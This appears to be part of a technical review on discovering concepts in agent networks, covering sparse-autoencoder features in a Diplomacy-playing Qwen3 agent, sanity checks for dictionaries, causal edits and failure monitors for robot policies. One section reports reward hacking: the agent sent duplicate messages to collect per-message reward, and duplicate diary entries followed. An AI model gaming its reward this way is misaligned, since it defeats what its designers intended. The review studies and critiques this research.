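Concepts are easier to name when the agent writes text, and a study of the board game Diplomacy tested whether the names help people. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, negotiating by message and often breaking their promises. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the language model Qwen3 to play and studied how its behaviour changed during training. They had 6,400 trajectories (complete records of play) from two training runs, one in which the agent improved and one in which it stopped improving. Most of the analysis used 900 trajectories from the successful run, each about 50,000 tokens long.

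They produced hypotheses from features in four steps:

1. A different language model, Gemma 3, read the transcripts, and a ready-made sparse autoencoder converted its activations into about 262,000 features.
2. For each feature, they calculated how its activity on the agent's own text correlated with the stage of training.
3. A language model described the features with the strongest correlations and rated how interesting each one was, from 1 to 5.
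4. They discarded features rated below 3, and a language model grouped the rest into "Meta-Features", each with a hypothesis such as "agents increasingly adopt imperial personas with royal titles".

For comparison, a second method used summaries instead of features. One language model summarised each game and then each batch of games, and another proposed hypotheses from the batch summaries.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each one came from. They judged whether each one was helpful enough to explore further and clear enough to apply to new examples. In a separate test, language models saw two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and decided which was which, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Thirty-two volunteers also did a similar task.

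| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Helped the model judge | Helped people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) | not tested |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but these were the least useful in both tests, partly because they describe long-term strategy, such as taking more risks, which a 250-token excerpt can't show. Grouping features helped because many were too narrow to be informative on their own. For example, "Empire" and "royal titles" together describe an agent that has started to play Napoleon, though each is a minor detail alone.

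The test behind the 90% mainly measures whether a description lets a reader recognise the behaviour. When the hypothesis was that a behaviour increases, the late excerpt came from a passage where the feature was active, and the early excerpt was random. A judge told that royal titles increase could pick the excerpt with titles and be right even if titles were equally common throughout training. When both excerpts were chosen at random, feature-based hypotheses improved accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 8 under the usual selection. Yan and colleagues also call the hypotheses counted in these shares significant, but the three examples they list from summaries have p-values between 0.65 and 0.75, far above the usual limit of 0.05.

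### When a plausible name makes people worse

The volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best grouped feature, in which the agent claims territory with phrases like "my territory" and "your domain", raised accuracy by 52 points, to 100%. Hypotheses about imperial role-play and ultimatums raised it by 35 and 32 points. The hypothesis that the agent increasingly negotiates in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points. Several of its excerpt pairs contained no foreign language, so the volunteers were looking for a clue that wasn't there. The worst hypothesis from summaries, that the agent struggles less with its tools, lowered accuracy by 48 points.

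These figures are rough. If half of the answers came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis had only about eight answers. Someone guessing eight times gets two or fewer right about 14% of the time, so a few of the hypotheses that seemed harmful may have scored badly by chance. The gap between the ratings and the results is still a good reason to test names on a task. In the Procgen study, people rated whether clusters seemed consistent and helpful, but the Diplomacy experts gave high ratings of this kind to hypotheses that then didn't help.

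Yan and colleagues also tried the hypotheses as advice, adding ten of them, with examples, to the instructions of an untrained agent playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games with the advice and ten without, but their test result (t = 2.91, p = 0.006) fits twenty games in each group. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a t of about 2.1 and a p-value just above 0.05. Because the agent received all ten hypotheses together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped.

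### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

Besides rewarding the agent for gaining territory, the designers gave it 0.02 reward for every message it sent during movement phases, to encourage negotiation. The most interesting discovery was a feature showing that the agent had begun sending duplicate messages late in training. This is reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and it is unsurprising given the reward for messages.

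Yan and colleagues found that the agent had also begun writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. A second feature tracked this behaviour, and simple text searches confirmed that both kinds of duplicate became more common late in the run. They conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that bring no reward.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one training run. The agent might have become more repetitive for some other reason, and retraining it without the reward for messages would help settle the question. Still, a designer listing concepts in advance might well have included repeated messages, since the reward encourages them, but would have had little reason to include repeated diary entries.

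Features also helped explain the unsuccessful run. One feature corresponded to the command that ends a phase of the game. Its activity began to differ between the two runs at batch 6, three batches before the rewards did, because only the successful agent was learning to use the command properly.

For concept discovery, the study's main limit is that its features came from running Gemma 3 on the transcripts, not from the Qwen3 agent's activations, so they describe the text the agent produced. If the agent represented a plan to betray an ally without writing it down, Gemma could at best infer the plan from the text. A feature may also reflect a distinction that Gemma makes and the agent doesn't. Researchers also can't switch off a Gemma feature inside Qwen3 to see what happens, so the interventions that supported the Sokoban and CoinRun findings aren't possible here. However, the method works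 on any agent whose transcripts are available, even if its weights are secret. It would not transfer easily to a robot arm, whose record consists of movements.

### What to do with concepts nobody can name

Every method leaves some concepts unnamed, including most of the later AlphaZero factors. Researchers often discard these concepts, which makes the remaining list look more complete than it is.

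The Diplomacy filter's instructions give the lowest interest rating to features that are "just formatting/punctuation". A filter like this would probably have removed the full-stop cue that Kantamneni and colleagues found in AI-written texts. The filter also brought little benefit, since about the same share of the groups helped the judge when Yan and colleagues grouped the features without it.

In the robot study, the failure-monitoring system uses only named features. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues calculated which direction in the activations would most strongly cause movement along +x, and examined the 20 features closest to it. Fourteen of them had the opposite label, −x, with a precision between 0.04 and 0.37, far too low to keep a name. When the researchers held one of these at a high value, the share of steps along +x rose from 36% to 100% and the robot failed every attempt. The naming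 rule excluded features with some of the strongest effects on the arm because they weren't active at the times the list of concepts could describe.

Researchers can test a concept before they name or describe it, and they may never need to do either. Pravetz identified his most important Go cluster only by number, and Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters unfamiliar concepts through examples alone.

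Testing every one is practical for 64 clusters but not for 16,384 features on a robot, so unnamed features must be ranked another way. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a classifier, trained on a hand-checked sample, to sort every feature that is ever active by properties such as how many episodes it appears in, how often it switches on and how long it stays on. These properties can be measured without naming the feature, and they can help separate a feature that appears throughout a task from one that appears in a single recording.

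Discarding a feature because a test found no effect is safer than discarding it because it has no name, but it can still be a mistake. An unnamed feature with no effect by itself may be one of several that have the same effect, as the joint edits to π0.5's backbone suggested. It is sensible to keep unnamed features under their numbers, test the highest-ranked ones, and publish how much of the agent's behaviour the named features do not explain.

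## Telling real concepts from artefacts of the method

A discovered concept can have a sensible name and still be spurious in one of three ways. The method might return it for any network, including one that has learned nothing. It might describe the game or the room without affecting the policy's decisions. Or it might correlate with the agent's actions without causing them. For example, the ball's height can correlate with the actions of a Pong agent that is actually following the enemy's paddle. Researchers have studied the first problem most, mainly in language models, and the few comparable results from games and robots partly conflict with those findings.

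### Dictionaries trained on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights were replaced by random numbers. The researchers trained sparse dictionaries on the activations of both, had a language model describe 100 features from each dictionary, and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test described earlier. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest.

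Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh random noise. This suggests why random networks score so well. A word normally enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers scramble those numbers without erasing which word it was. For example, one feature from an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and its description mentions academic papers and court documents. The description roughly matches when the feature is active, even though the network had learned nothing about documents.

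Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as it should if those layers compute more abstract things, while features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The researchers claim that a high average description score can't show that dictionaries find something real in trained models, but they don't claim that dictionaries find nothing real.

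Board games gave the opposite result. As well as the large difference in chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries recovered the Othello board with a score of 0.95 from a trained network and 0.08 from a random one. The difference in coverage was smaller, at 0.52 and 0.27. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts tend to be rare and tied to particular words. The two studies also measured different things. The game networks received only lists of moves, so a network has to compute that a knight is on f3, whereas a feature that detects one word can get a good description without any computation. An agent that sees the screen may be closer to the language case, because the ball is already in its input.

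No feature from Ahmed and colleagues' untrained copy of the robot policy OpenVLA kept a name, which is encouraging, but 84% of those features were never active, so the dictionary may have fitted badly. Random directions inside a trained policy were a harder baseline to beat. The researchers applied their naming rule to LingBot-VLA, a policy for two-armed robots, with 74 possible concepts for each of two tasks. The table shows how many concepts had at least one candidate that kept its name on new attempts.

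| Candidates | Lifting a pot | Pressing a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, first seed | 37 | 16 |
| Dictionary, second seed | 39 | 23 |
| Single activations | 29 | 14 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 |
| Dictionary with shuffled labels | 0 | 0 |

The zeros show that the naming rule isn't too lenient. Random directions pass because many directions in this part of the network follow the movement the network is about to output. On the bell task, the first dictionary yielded 16 named concepts, only four more than random directions did, so the count of 16 alone would make the result look much better than it was.

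### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Another baseline keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted versions, using the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One kept every feature's direction fixed at its random starting value. Another fixed the encoder, which determines what activates each feature. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for directions at right angles.)

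The table shows results for Gemma. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" changes the country the model gives for the city without changing other facts.

| Dictionary | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
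| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Descriptions of soft-frozen features were also almost as accurate as those of trained features (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

Their conclusion is sound, but the soft-frozen dictionary is much less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a component of 0.8 along its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given one, so an increase to 0.6 allows a great deal of learning. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. But when a probe could use only the single best feature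 for a concept, frozen directions matched the trained dictionary at 0.70 in one setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Missing rare features matters for agents because the situations that cause failures are often rare.

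A good measure should also give a high score to a dictionary known to be correct. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore includes a perfect dictionary, made from the true features of artificial data, alongside random and shuffled ones. Korznikov and colleagues did not test game or robot policies, but their frozen dictionaries would be easy to try there. OpenVLA's failures with a nearly perfect reconstruction suggest that closed-loop success would be a stricter test than variance explained.

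### Features that change with the random seed

If a dictionary uncovers the features a network really has, retraining it from a different random start should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximise total similarity, once using the features' directions and once using their encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

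For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, and longer training increased it. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies that used smaller L1 dictionaries had reported over 90% overlap for GPT-2.

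A feature with a good description may not appear in both dictionaries. One feature detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated.

Robot policies have given mixed results. Ahmed and colleagues report that two OpenVLA dictionaries shared 81–83% of their named features, and that 73% of the shared features had the same name in both. These figures aren't comparable with the 30% for Llama, because they count only features that passed the tests of precision, recall and frequency. The top five features in Jin and colleagues' robot study were much less stable, as were Pravetz's clusters of Go positions.

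Similar directions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two features can point the same way but be active at different times. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) instead compared features by their effect on a network's output, using two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted a feature's contribution at one layer and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with the feature's partner from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

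Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners. Chance therefore doesn't explain the passes, but in the worst setting nearly nine in ten features did not have the same effect as their partner. Someone who removes a harmful feature based on one dictionary should check that a second dictionary leads to the same edit.

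### Why many decompositions fit equally well

Part of this disagreement is unavoidable. Suppose a Pong agent's activations at some layer are just two numbers, the height of its own paddle, p, and the height of the ball, b, both measured from the middle of the screen. Suppose also that the two vary independently, each with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new quantities:

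u = (b + p)/√2 and v = (b − p)/√2.

The original values can be recovered from u and v, since b = (u + v)/√2 and p = (u − v)/√2. A state with p = 3 and b = 1 becomes u = 2.83 and v = −1.41, and the sum of squares is 10 either way. The new quantities are also independent, with the same bell-shaped distribution as the old ones. Activations alone therefore provide no basis for choosing "paddle height" and "ball height" over u and v, or over axes at any other angle, however much data there is. Statisticians say that the concepts are not identifiable.

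The rotated description isn't obviously worse either, because v is proportional to the distance the paddle still has to travel to reach the ball, and the agent may well act on that distance. To choose between the descriptions, a method needs another assumption about concepts or more information, such as the agent's actions.

Sparse dictionaries assume that few concepts are present at once. Suppose p and b are now two things that are either absent (0) or present (1):

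| What is present | Total strength using p and b | Total strength using u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of them | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 |

(These totals ignore signs; an actual sparse autoencoder would need an extra feature for negative values of v.) The sparsity penalty favours the original axes if the two things usually occur separately, and the mixture if they usually occur together. This is how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionaries merged concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no objective based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without additional assumptions.

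Something like this rotation seems to happen in real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries, differing only in their seeds, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. (The average is higher than the figures of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and a stricter test that also compared encoder weights.) Although the unstable features did not reappear individually, together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. In the Pong example, this would be like every run finding the plane that contains p and b, but with different axes within it.

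The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of stable features and groups of unstable ones, making the unstable groups four times as large because their features were active less often. Switching off the unstable features still made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage. So when a set of features is unstable, it makes sense to report the region they share rather than name the individual features.

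### Concepts that belong to the environment

Even a stable, easily named concept may appear in the activations only because it was present in the input. Ahmed and colleagues measured this by probing π0.5 as it ran on a physical robot. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Part of π0.5 | Trained | Untrained |
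|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| Action expert | 0.997–0.999 | 0.51 |

The trained backbone scored 0.998, but an untrained one scored 0.87, about three-quarters of the way from chance to the trained score, because it still receives the camera image and the positions of the robot's joints. The trained score is therefore not strong evidence by itself that training taught the backbone these concepts. In the action expert, however, the concepts were present only after training.

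A simple property of the input, such as position, can also serve as a baseline. Some features in OpenVLA and π0.5 were named after the object in one patch of the camera image. If the object is usually in the same place, such a feature could match its name just by responding to that position. For the "basket" feature in π0.5, position alone gave a precision of 0.09, compared with 0.92 for the feature, so the feature evidently responds to more than position.

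These comparisons show whether a network has computed a concept, but not whether it acts on it.

### False hits among 2,048 features

To find the features that matter, a researcher might test each one for a link with the agent's behaviour. The number of tests then becomes a problem. Jin and colleagues' dictionaries for the backbone of π0.5, for example, had 2,048 features each. Suppose that none of the features in one dictionary has any effect. A test at the usual 5% level wrongly reports an effect one time in 20, so the researcher should expect

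2,048 × 0.05 ≈ 102

features that appear to matter. If the dictionary contains another 50 features that really do matter, and the test detects 80% of them, the researcher gets 40 true hits among about 142. More than 70% of the "important" features would then be false, and a language model could probably supply a plausible name for many of them.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here means accepting only results with a p-value below about 0.000024. This keeps the chance of even one false hit under 5% but misses many weak effects. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the features selected.

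Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, which are artificial decoys for the features. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original does, but the procedure that generates it never uses the outcome that the researcher wants to predict. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for every feature.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from all the features and knockoffs together.
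3. For each feature j, calculate W = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ is the weight on the feature and β̃ⱼ the weight on its knockoff.
4. Select the features with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t for which

   (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The researcher can therefore estimate how many useless features won by at least a given margin by counting the features that lost by at least that margin. The parameter q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.

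Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. From a dictionary of 32,768 features, he kept the 512 with the highest average activity. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below their knockoffs by the threshold margin of 0.158 or more.

This is a clear improvement on picking features that look relevant, but Enkhbayar draws conclusions from it that it doesn't support. He concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. But the method limits how many irrelevant features are selected, not how many relevant ones are missed, so some of the rejected features may matter. He also describes the features with the most negative values of W as misleading, although about half of all useless features should have negative values. The guarantee also assumes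 that the knockoffs imitate the features accurately. His knockoffs come from a Gaussian distribution, whereas the activity of sparse features is zero most of the time and never negative.

The outcome here was a human label for the sentence, so a selected feature contains information about the text that the model may or may not use. A study of an agent should use the agent's action as the outcome instead. Even then, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, the method finds associations, not causes.

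Knockoffs also work badly for shortcuts. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle have a correlation of 0.996. With Enkhbayar's procedure, each would have a correlation of about 0.99 with its own knockoff, so neither could score clearly higher than its knockoff and the method would probably select neither. The procedure also uses a single setting for how much every knockoff may differ from its original, so one pair of nearly identical features would weaken the test for all the others.

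### Testing causes by changing the network

To find out whether a concept causes behaviour, researchers change it inside the network. They do this in three main ways:

- Ablation removes the concept's contribution, which tests whether the policy needs it.
- Replacement substitutes the value that the concept had in another recorded state, as in the Paris and Tokyo test.
- Clamping holds the concept at a chosen value, which tests whether that is enough to produce the behaviour.

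A change in behaviour after an edit isn't enough to show that a concept is real, because almost any large enough edit disrupts a network. The edit needs a matched control of the same size, at the same layer and for the same number of steps, but in an unrelated direction. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped named features in OpenVLA, they used two such controls: other active features held at the same multiple of their own maximum, and random directions of equal length. For the 12 movement directions in which clamping a named feature worked, neither control raised the share of steps in that direction by more than 8 percentage points.

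In π0.5, clamping random features as a control changed the share of steps along +x from 36% to 48% in one comparison and to 22% in another, so shifts of this size in that policy are not evidence for any particular concept.

Random directions are also a weak control, because a network's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that matter. Other active features and principal components are stricter controls. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, principal components did about as well as dictionary features.

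An edit is much stronger evidence that a concept is real if it has a specific effect, such as making a robot's arm go up as the researcher predicted, or making an agent hit buzzsaws and nothing else. If the edit only makes the robot fail, many unrelated edits could have done the same.

### Edits that create unfamiliar states

An edit can also put the network into a state it never reaches by itself, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally decides. Ahmed and colleagues held features, at every step, at 1.5 times the highest value seen while fitting the dictionary. Their results show that these features can drive the arm, but are weaker evidence that the features do so in ordinary operation.

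Keeping every value within its normal range doesn't solve this, because the combination of values can still be new. Suppose a Pong network represents the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09. If a researcher leaves the ball at +1 and changes the paddle from +1 to −1, both values are still normal, but their difference is now 2, about 22 standard deviations from its mean.

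Yet this is the edit that would reveal the shortcut. Two concepts that always go together in training can be separated only by a state that training never produced, so a researcher who stays within familiar states can't find out which of them the agent follows. There are still ways to make the result easier to trust:

- Start small. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, it is less likely to be an artefact of an extreme value. When Ahmed and colleagues changed three features in π0.5 without letting the robot act on the result, the planned movement changed in proportion to the size of the edit.
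- Look at the immediate action before letting the agent continue. After 20 edited steps, a robot may be facing a scene it has never seen, and its later mistakes may have more to do with the scene than with the concept.
- Change the environment when that is possible. Hiding the enemy's paddle also creates an unfamiliar state, but the network processes it in the normal way, and the same thing could happen in use.

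### What agreement can rule out

One way to address all these doubts is to trust only concepts that recur when the analysis is repeated. In stability selection, a researcher repeats the analysis on many random subsets of the data and keeps whatever appears in most of them. Gerasimov and colleagues took a similar approach with dictionaries trained with different random seeds. They pooled the dictionaries' features, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

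Repeating the method with different random seeds and data subsets filters out results that depend on a particular seed or sample, but not mistakes that every run makes. If ordinary Pong leads a dictionary to merge the ball and the enemy's paddle into one feature, the same merged feature will probably appear with every seed and subset, so it will look extremely stable.

Testing concepts in new environments can expose such mistakes if those environments break the relevant correlation. Ahmed and colleagues required concept names in OpenVLA to hold both from new starting positions and on a task not used to train the dictionary or choose the names. A name that depends on the details of one task is unlikely to pass this test. But new levels of CoinRun would not have exposed the coin factor, because the coin is at the end of those levels too. To expose it, somebody had to move the coin, which required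 already suspecting that its position mattered.

A third reply is to look for agreement between different methods, but results from π0.5 show that methods can agree without finding what causes an action. Ahmed and colleagues calculated the direction in its activations that most strongly causes each of several actions. They compared it with nine named dictionary features, four combinations of such features, and four probes trained on labelled data. All 17 pointed somewhat against the causal direction, with cosine similarities between −0.08 and −0.26. The dictionary and the probes agreed because both look for directions that predict an action, and in this network those directions differ from the ones that produce it. Agreement between a dictionary and a probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept causes behaviour. Agreement between either of them and an edit, or a change to the game itself,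 is much stronger evidence, because those tests can fail even when a direction predicts the action perfectly.

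## Using discovered concepts to find and correct failures

Three robot studies from 2026 used sparse features to predict failures, describe them or retrain a policy to avoid them. Predictions from these features were about as good as predictions from the raw activations, and the retraining nearly doubled the share of fully successful attempts. In all three studies, the researchers supplied labels showing which attempts had failed. An attempt that succeeds through a shortcut would not be labeled a failure, and no published study appears to have tested whether discovered concepts help people find a shortcut in a game-playing agent.

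### An alarm built on named features

Ahmed and colleagues built a failure monitor, MIND, from the robot-policy features that had passed their naming tests. At every step it records five numbers for each feature: whether the feature is active, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it switched on or off in the last 16. A logistic model turns the whole list z into a failure score:

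s = w·z + w₀.

The researchers fit the weights w using frames from successful attempts as negative examples. The positive examples were frames from failed attempts, starting at the point where each one went wrong. They defined that point as the last time the robot dropped the object, or the time by which 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt had not, whichever came first. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

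The main baseline was the same kind of monitor fitted to the policy's full activations. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones and, in brackets, the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and task | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
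| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

The two monitors perform similarly on almost every task. The one using named features has a practical advantage on the simulated π0.5 tasks, where it caught 99% of failures instead of 95%, typically 10 steps after the attempt went wrong instead of 25. It also raised alarms sooner than a simple timer that goes off when an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones. The timer was 49 to 158 steps late, compared with 10 to 28 for the named features. So restricting the monitor to named features reduces accuracy only slightly, but good detection doesn't require discovered concepts.

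On the physical robot, the confidence intervals for both monitors include chance performance. The operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, so few frames showed the failure. One variant caught 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm in eight successes, but it was the best of several the researchers tried, so these results are probably optimistic.

### Explaining the alarm

The advantage of named features should be that they explain the failure. When the score is linear, it splits exactly into one term per input:

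s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ),

where the bars mark averages over successful frames. Adding up the terms for all features with the same name gives that concept's contribution, and a language model turns the largest contributions into a short note.

In one OpenVLA failure, the alarm went off 32 steps after the attempt went wrong. The decision to close the gripper supplied 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had been active. Someone watching the robot would see the gripper close short of the bowl but couldn't tell whether the policy had misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. The note supports the second explanation.

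Such notes are often wrong about what kind of failure occurred. The language model named the right category for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right for 16. For π0.5, the model was right 33% of the time and the rule 36%. When the model answered questions about OpenVLA's grasping, holding, placing and movement, 85–89% of its answers matched the record of active features. So the notes match the record fairly well, but the record doesn't distinguish the kinds of failure.

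Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the task phases that their concepts cover. This is another case of vocabulary circularity, because every name came from the researchers' fixed list. If the cause of a failure isn't on that list, the note can only mention something else.

### Success and failure patterns in 500 attempts

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) found features first and described them afterward, without a fixed list of names. They ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of ten tasks, and 51.6% of the attempts succeeded. They then trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on layer 0 activations, averaged over the camera image, and averaged the features over 40 steps to predict whether each attempt would succeed.

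On held-out attempts, the predictor's AUROC was 0.81 with features and 0.80 with raw activations. The features come from layer 0, at the start of the network, so they may mostly describe what the camera shows. A comparison with a predictor that used only the images would have tested whether the policy's own processing adds anything.

A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues tested whether it could by restoring saved simulator states, running the policy about four times from each with some randomness, and counting the successes. They defined the "point of no return" as the first tested moment after which estimated success stayed at or below 10%. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with features and 0.65 with raw activations, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

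The alarm threshold forces a poor trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. At a predicted failure probability of 0.5, the alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful attempts. At 0.9, it went off in only 14% of successful attempts but caught just 33% of failures in time.

To find features linked to outcomes, the researchers took, for each feature, the 30 attempts in which its 40-step average was highest and counted how many succeeded. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 failed, and they came from four tasks. The robot was typically almost motionless beside an object, such as a moka pot that it had touched but not lifted.

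Three other features also had 29 failures in their top 30, but these are less impressive. All their top attempts came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, and the policy succeeded at it only 12% of the time. A feature that only detected this task would average about 26 failures in its top 30. Thirty attempts drawn at random from the task would include at least 29 failures about 3% of the time, which isn't rare when searching 2,048 features. Failed attempts also ran to the time limit, so every feature had more chances to reach a high peak in them.

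A vision-language model described what happened as each feature became active. Another judge then used the descriptions to recognise new clips of the same feature, with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when given a different feature's description. One description did worse than chance. The vision-language model classed only two of the six failure descriptions as early signs of trouble, and both belonged to feature 480. Rogers and colleagues rightly call the features "markers" of outcomes rather than causes, because they didn't edit any of them.

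### Training a policy to stop acting on a missing object

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) changed the policy itself to mitigate "state hallucination", in which a robot acts as if it had achieved something that it hasn't. For example, the gripper closes without grasping anything, but the arm still moves to the destination and the gripper opens.

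They sorted attempts into clean successes, failures with hallucination and failures without it. For each feature, they measured its strength separately in different parts of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and averaged its peak strength over each group of attempts. The hallucination score of a feature in a region is

m(hallucinated failure) − ½[m(clean success) + m(other failure)],

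where m is that average. A similar score identifies features associated with clean success. After adjusting the first score to favour features that separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers selected five feature–region pairs to suppress and five to strengthen.

Their method, SOUL, then fine-tunes the policy to reduce the first five on hallucinated failures and increase the other five on clean successes. The dictionary stays fixed during fine-tuning, and the robot doesn't need it afterwards. They knew of no earlier method for making robot policies unlearn a behaviour, so they adapted gradient ascent, which trains the policy away from the actions it took in hallucinated failures.

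| Policy | Training | Attempts with hallucination | Task success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Original | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenVLA | Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| π0.5 | Original | 40.0% | 41.9% | 39.0% |
| π0.5 | Gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| π0.5 | SOUL | 22.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

On a physical robot, over 50 attempts with the two policies, SOUL raised clean success by an average of 20 percentage points. This is the best evidence so far that discovered features can help correct a robot policy. It doesn't show that the features themselves were responsible, though, because gradient ascent wrecked both policies and is therefore a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues don't report results for ordinary fine-tuning on the successful attempts or for SOUL with ten randomly chosen features, which would both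 have been stronger baselines.

Their other tests suggest that how the features are selected matters somewhat. Hallucination remained in 33.5% of attempts with the full method, 39.9% with a simpler score for choosing which features to suppress, and 45.8% when the method ignored the regions of the image.

### Failures that outcome labels miss

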